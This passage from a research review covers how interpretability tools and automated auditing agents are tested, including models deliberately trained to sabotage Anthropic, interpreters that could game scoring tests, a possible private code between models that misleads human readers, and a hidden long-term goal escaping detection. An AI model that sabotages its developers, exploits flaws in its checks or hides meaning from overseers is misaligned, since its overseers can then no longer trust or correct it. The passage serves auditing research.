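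The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When the concept did cause the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly said so in only 0.6% of cases. This may explain why the same kinds of tool do better in auditing games, where naming a suspicious theme is often enough. CHIVE shows that success in those games doesn't guarantee useful explanations of natural behaviour. It doesn't prove that the tools succeeded there because someone had planted the behaviour, since the two tests also differ in other ways.

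Investigations that rely on conversation have had some success with real models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of Anthropic's automated investigators found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found behaviours of Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". An investigator that flagged every model would catch every saboteur, so tests must also measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, therefore included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

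### Could a test replace the labels?

If a test can score explanations without labels, researchers could also use it for training. Instead of minimising the difference between the interpreter's output I(M) and a label y, they would

maximise over I:  (1/n) · [ S(I(M₁), M₁) + … + S(I(Mₙ), Mₙ) ],

where S is the score that the explanation gets when researchers test it on the subject model. Researchers have already tried simple versions. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 project by Choi and others, who generated several explanations for each neuron and fine-tuned Llama on those with the best scores. He and colleagues' feature interpreter and the natural language autoencoders also learn from the subject model's activations.

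CHIVE's experiments can also supply a training signal. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source, and on the established test of whether removing a hint would change an answer. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 with an expensive model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. The answers come from running the subject model, so they remain valid even if the investigator's theory is wrong. But training the models to write explanations gave mixed results. The answers also cover only the model's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

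A more ambitious proposal would reward an interpreter for being useful on tasks it has never seen:

1. The interpreter analyses the subject model once, before anyone has chosen the tasks.
2. A second model uses this analysis to answer questions about the subject model, such as which training example would improve it most.
3. The second model also answers the questions without the analysis.
4. The reward is the gain in accuracy, plus a bonus for any computation saved.

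The best questions would take a lot of computation to answer by running the subject model, but have answers that researchers can check. Nobody would have to write down the mechanism, yet an interpreter that found it could use it to answer many different questions. The interpreter might also succeed in other ways, such as by discovering a faster search method or producing notes that only another network can use. In *Pando*, a small-scale automated search for better methods ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours and improved only slightly on an existing gradient-based method.

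Another option is to reward short explanations that predict well. Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no", and each is equally common. Listing its answers to 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 bits. With an explanation that predicts a share p of the answers correctly, someone who wants to reconstruct them needs only the explanation and the corrections, which take about −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits per input. The best explanation has the lowest total:

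| Explanation | Length in bits | Answers predicted | Total for 1,000 inputs | Total for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Short | 200 | 95% | 486 | 3,064 |
| Long | 600 | 99% | 681 | 1,408 |

The short explanation scores better on 1,000 inputs and the long one on 10,000, so researchers would still have to decide how much detail they want. They would also have to decide what the explanation must predict. If it only has to predict outputs, the two XOR networks have the same best explanation. Requiring the explanation to predict activations too would reward an interpreter for telling the networks apart.

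### Learning the test instead of the model

Training on any of these scores would also reward an interpreter for exploiting the test's flaws. For example, Chen found that a small model trained to predict activations on the flawed Neuronpedia passages lost 63% of its score on naturally cut text. The same kind of model trained without explanations still reached 83% of the original model's score on new passages of the flawed type, so most of what the original model learned apparently had nothing to do with explanations.

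If the model that writes explanations and the model that uses them train together, they could also develop a private code. For example, "banana" might come to mean "active after commas". The explanation would predict activations well but mislead readers. Bills and his co-authors considered this danger and checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This check would catch obvious nonsense, but people may also prefer a false explanation that sounds sensible.

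An interpreter rewarded by a language model's opinion could learn that model's biases. To guard against this, researchers can calculate the reward from the subject model's measured behaviour. They can also hold back whole types of task for the final test, not just new examples of familiar types. The second model, which makes the predictions, should have no way to run the subject model during the test. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this restriction because the predictor could otherwise get the answer by experiment. Researchers could also keep a collection of networks with planted programs out of training and use it only for checking.

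None of these safeguards helps with questions that the training tasks don't cover. Researchers can reward only answers they can check, and they can't yet check whether a model is secretly working towards a distant goal. If such a goal affects the model's behaviour only in situations much longer than any in the training tasks, an interpreter could earn the full reward without learning to detect it.
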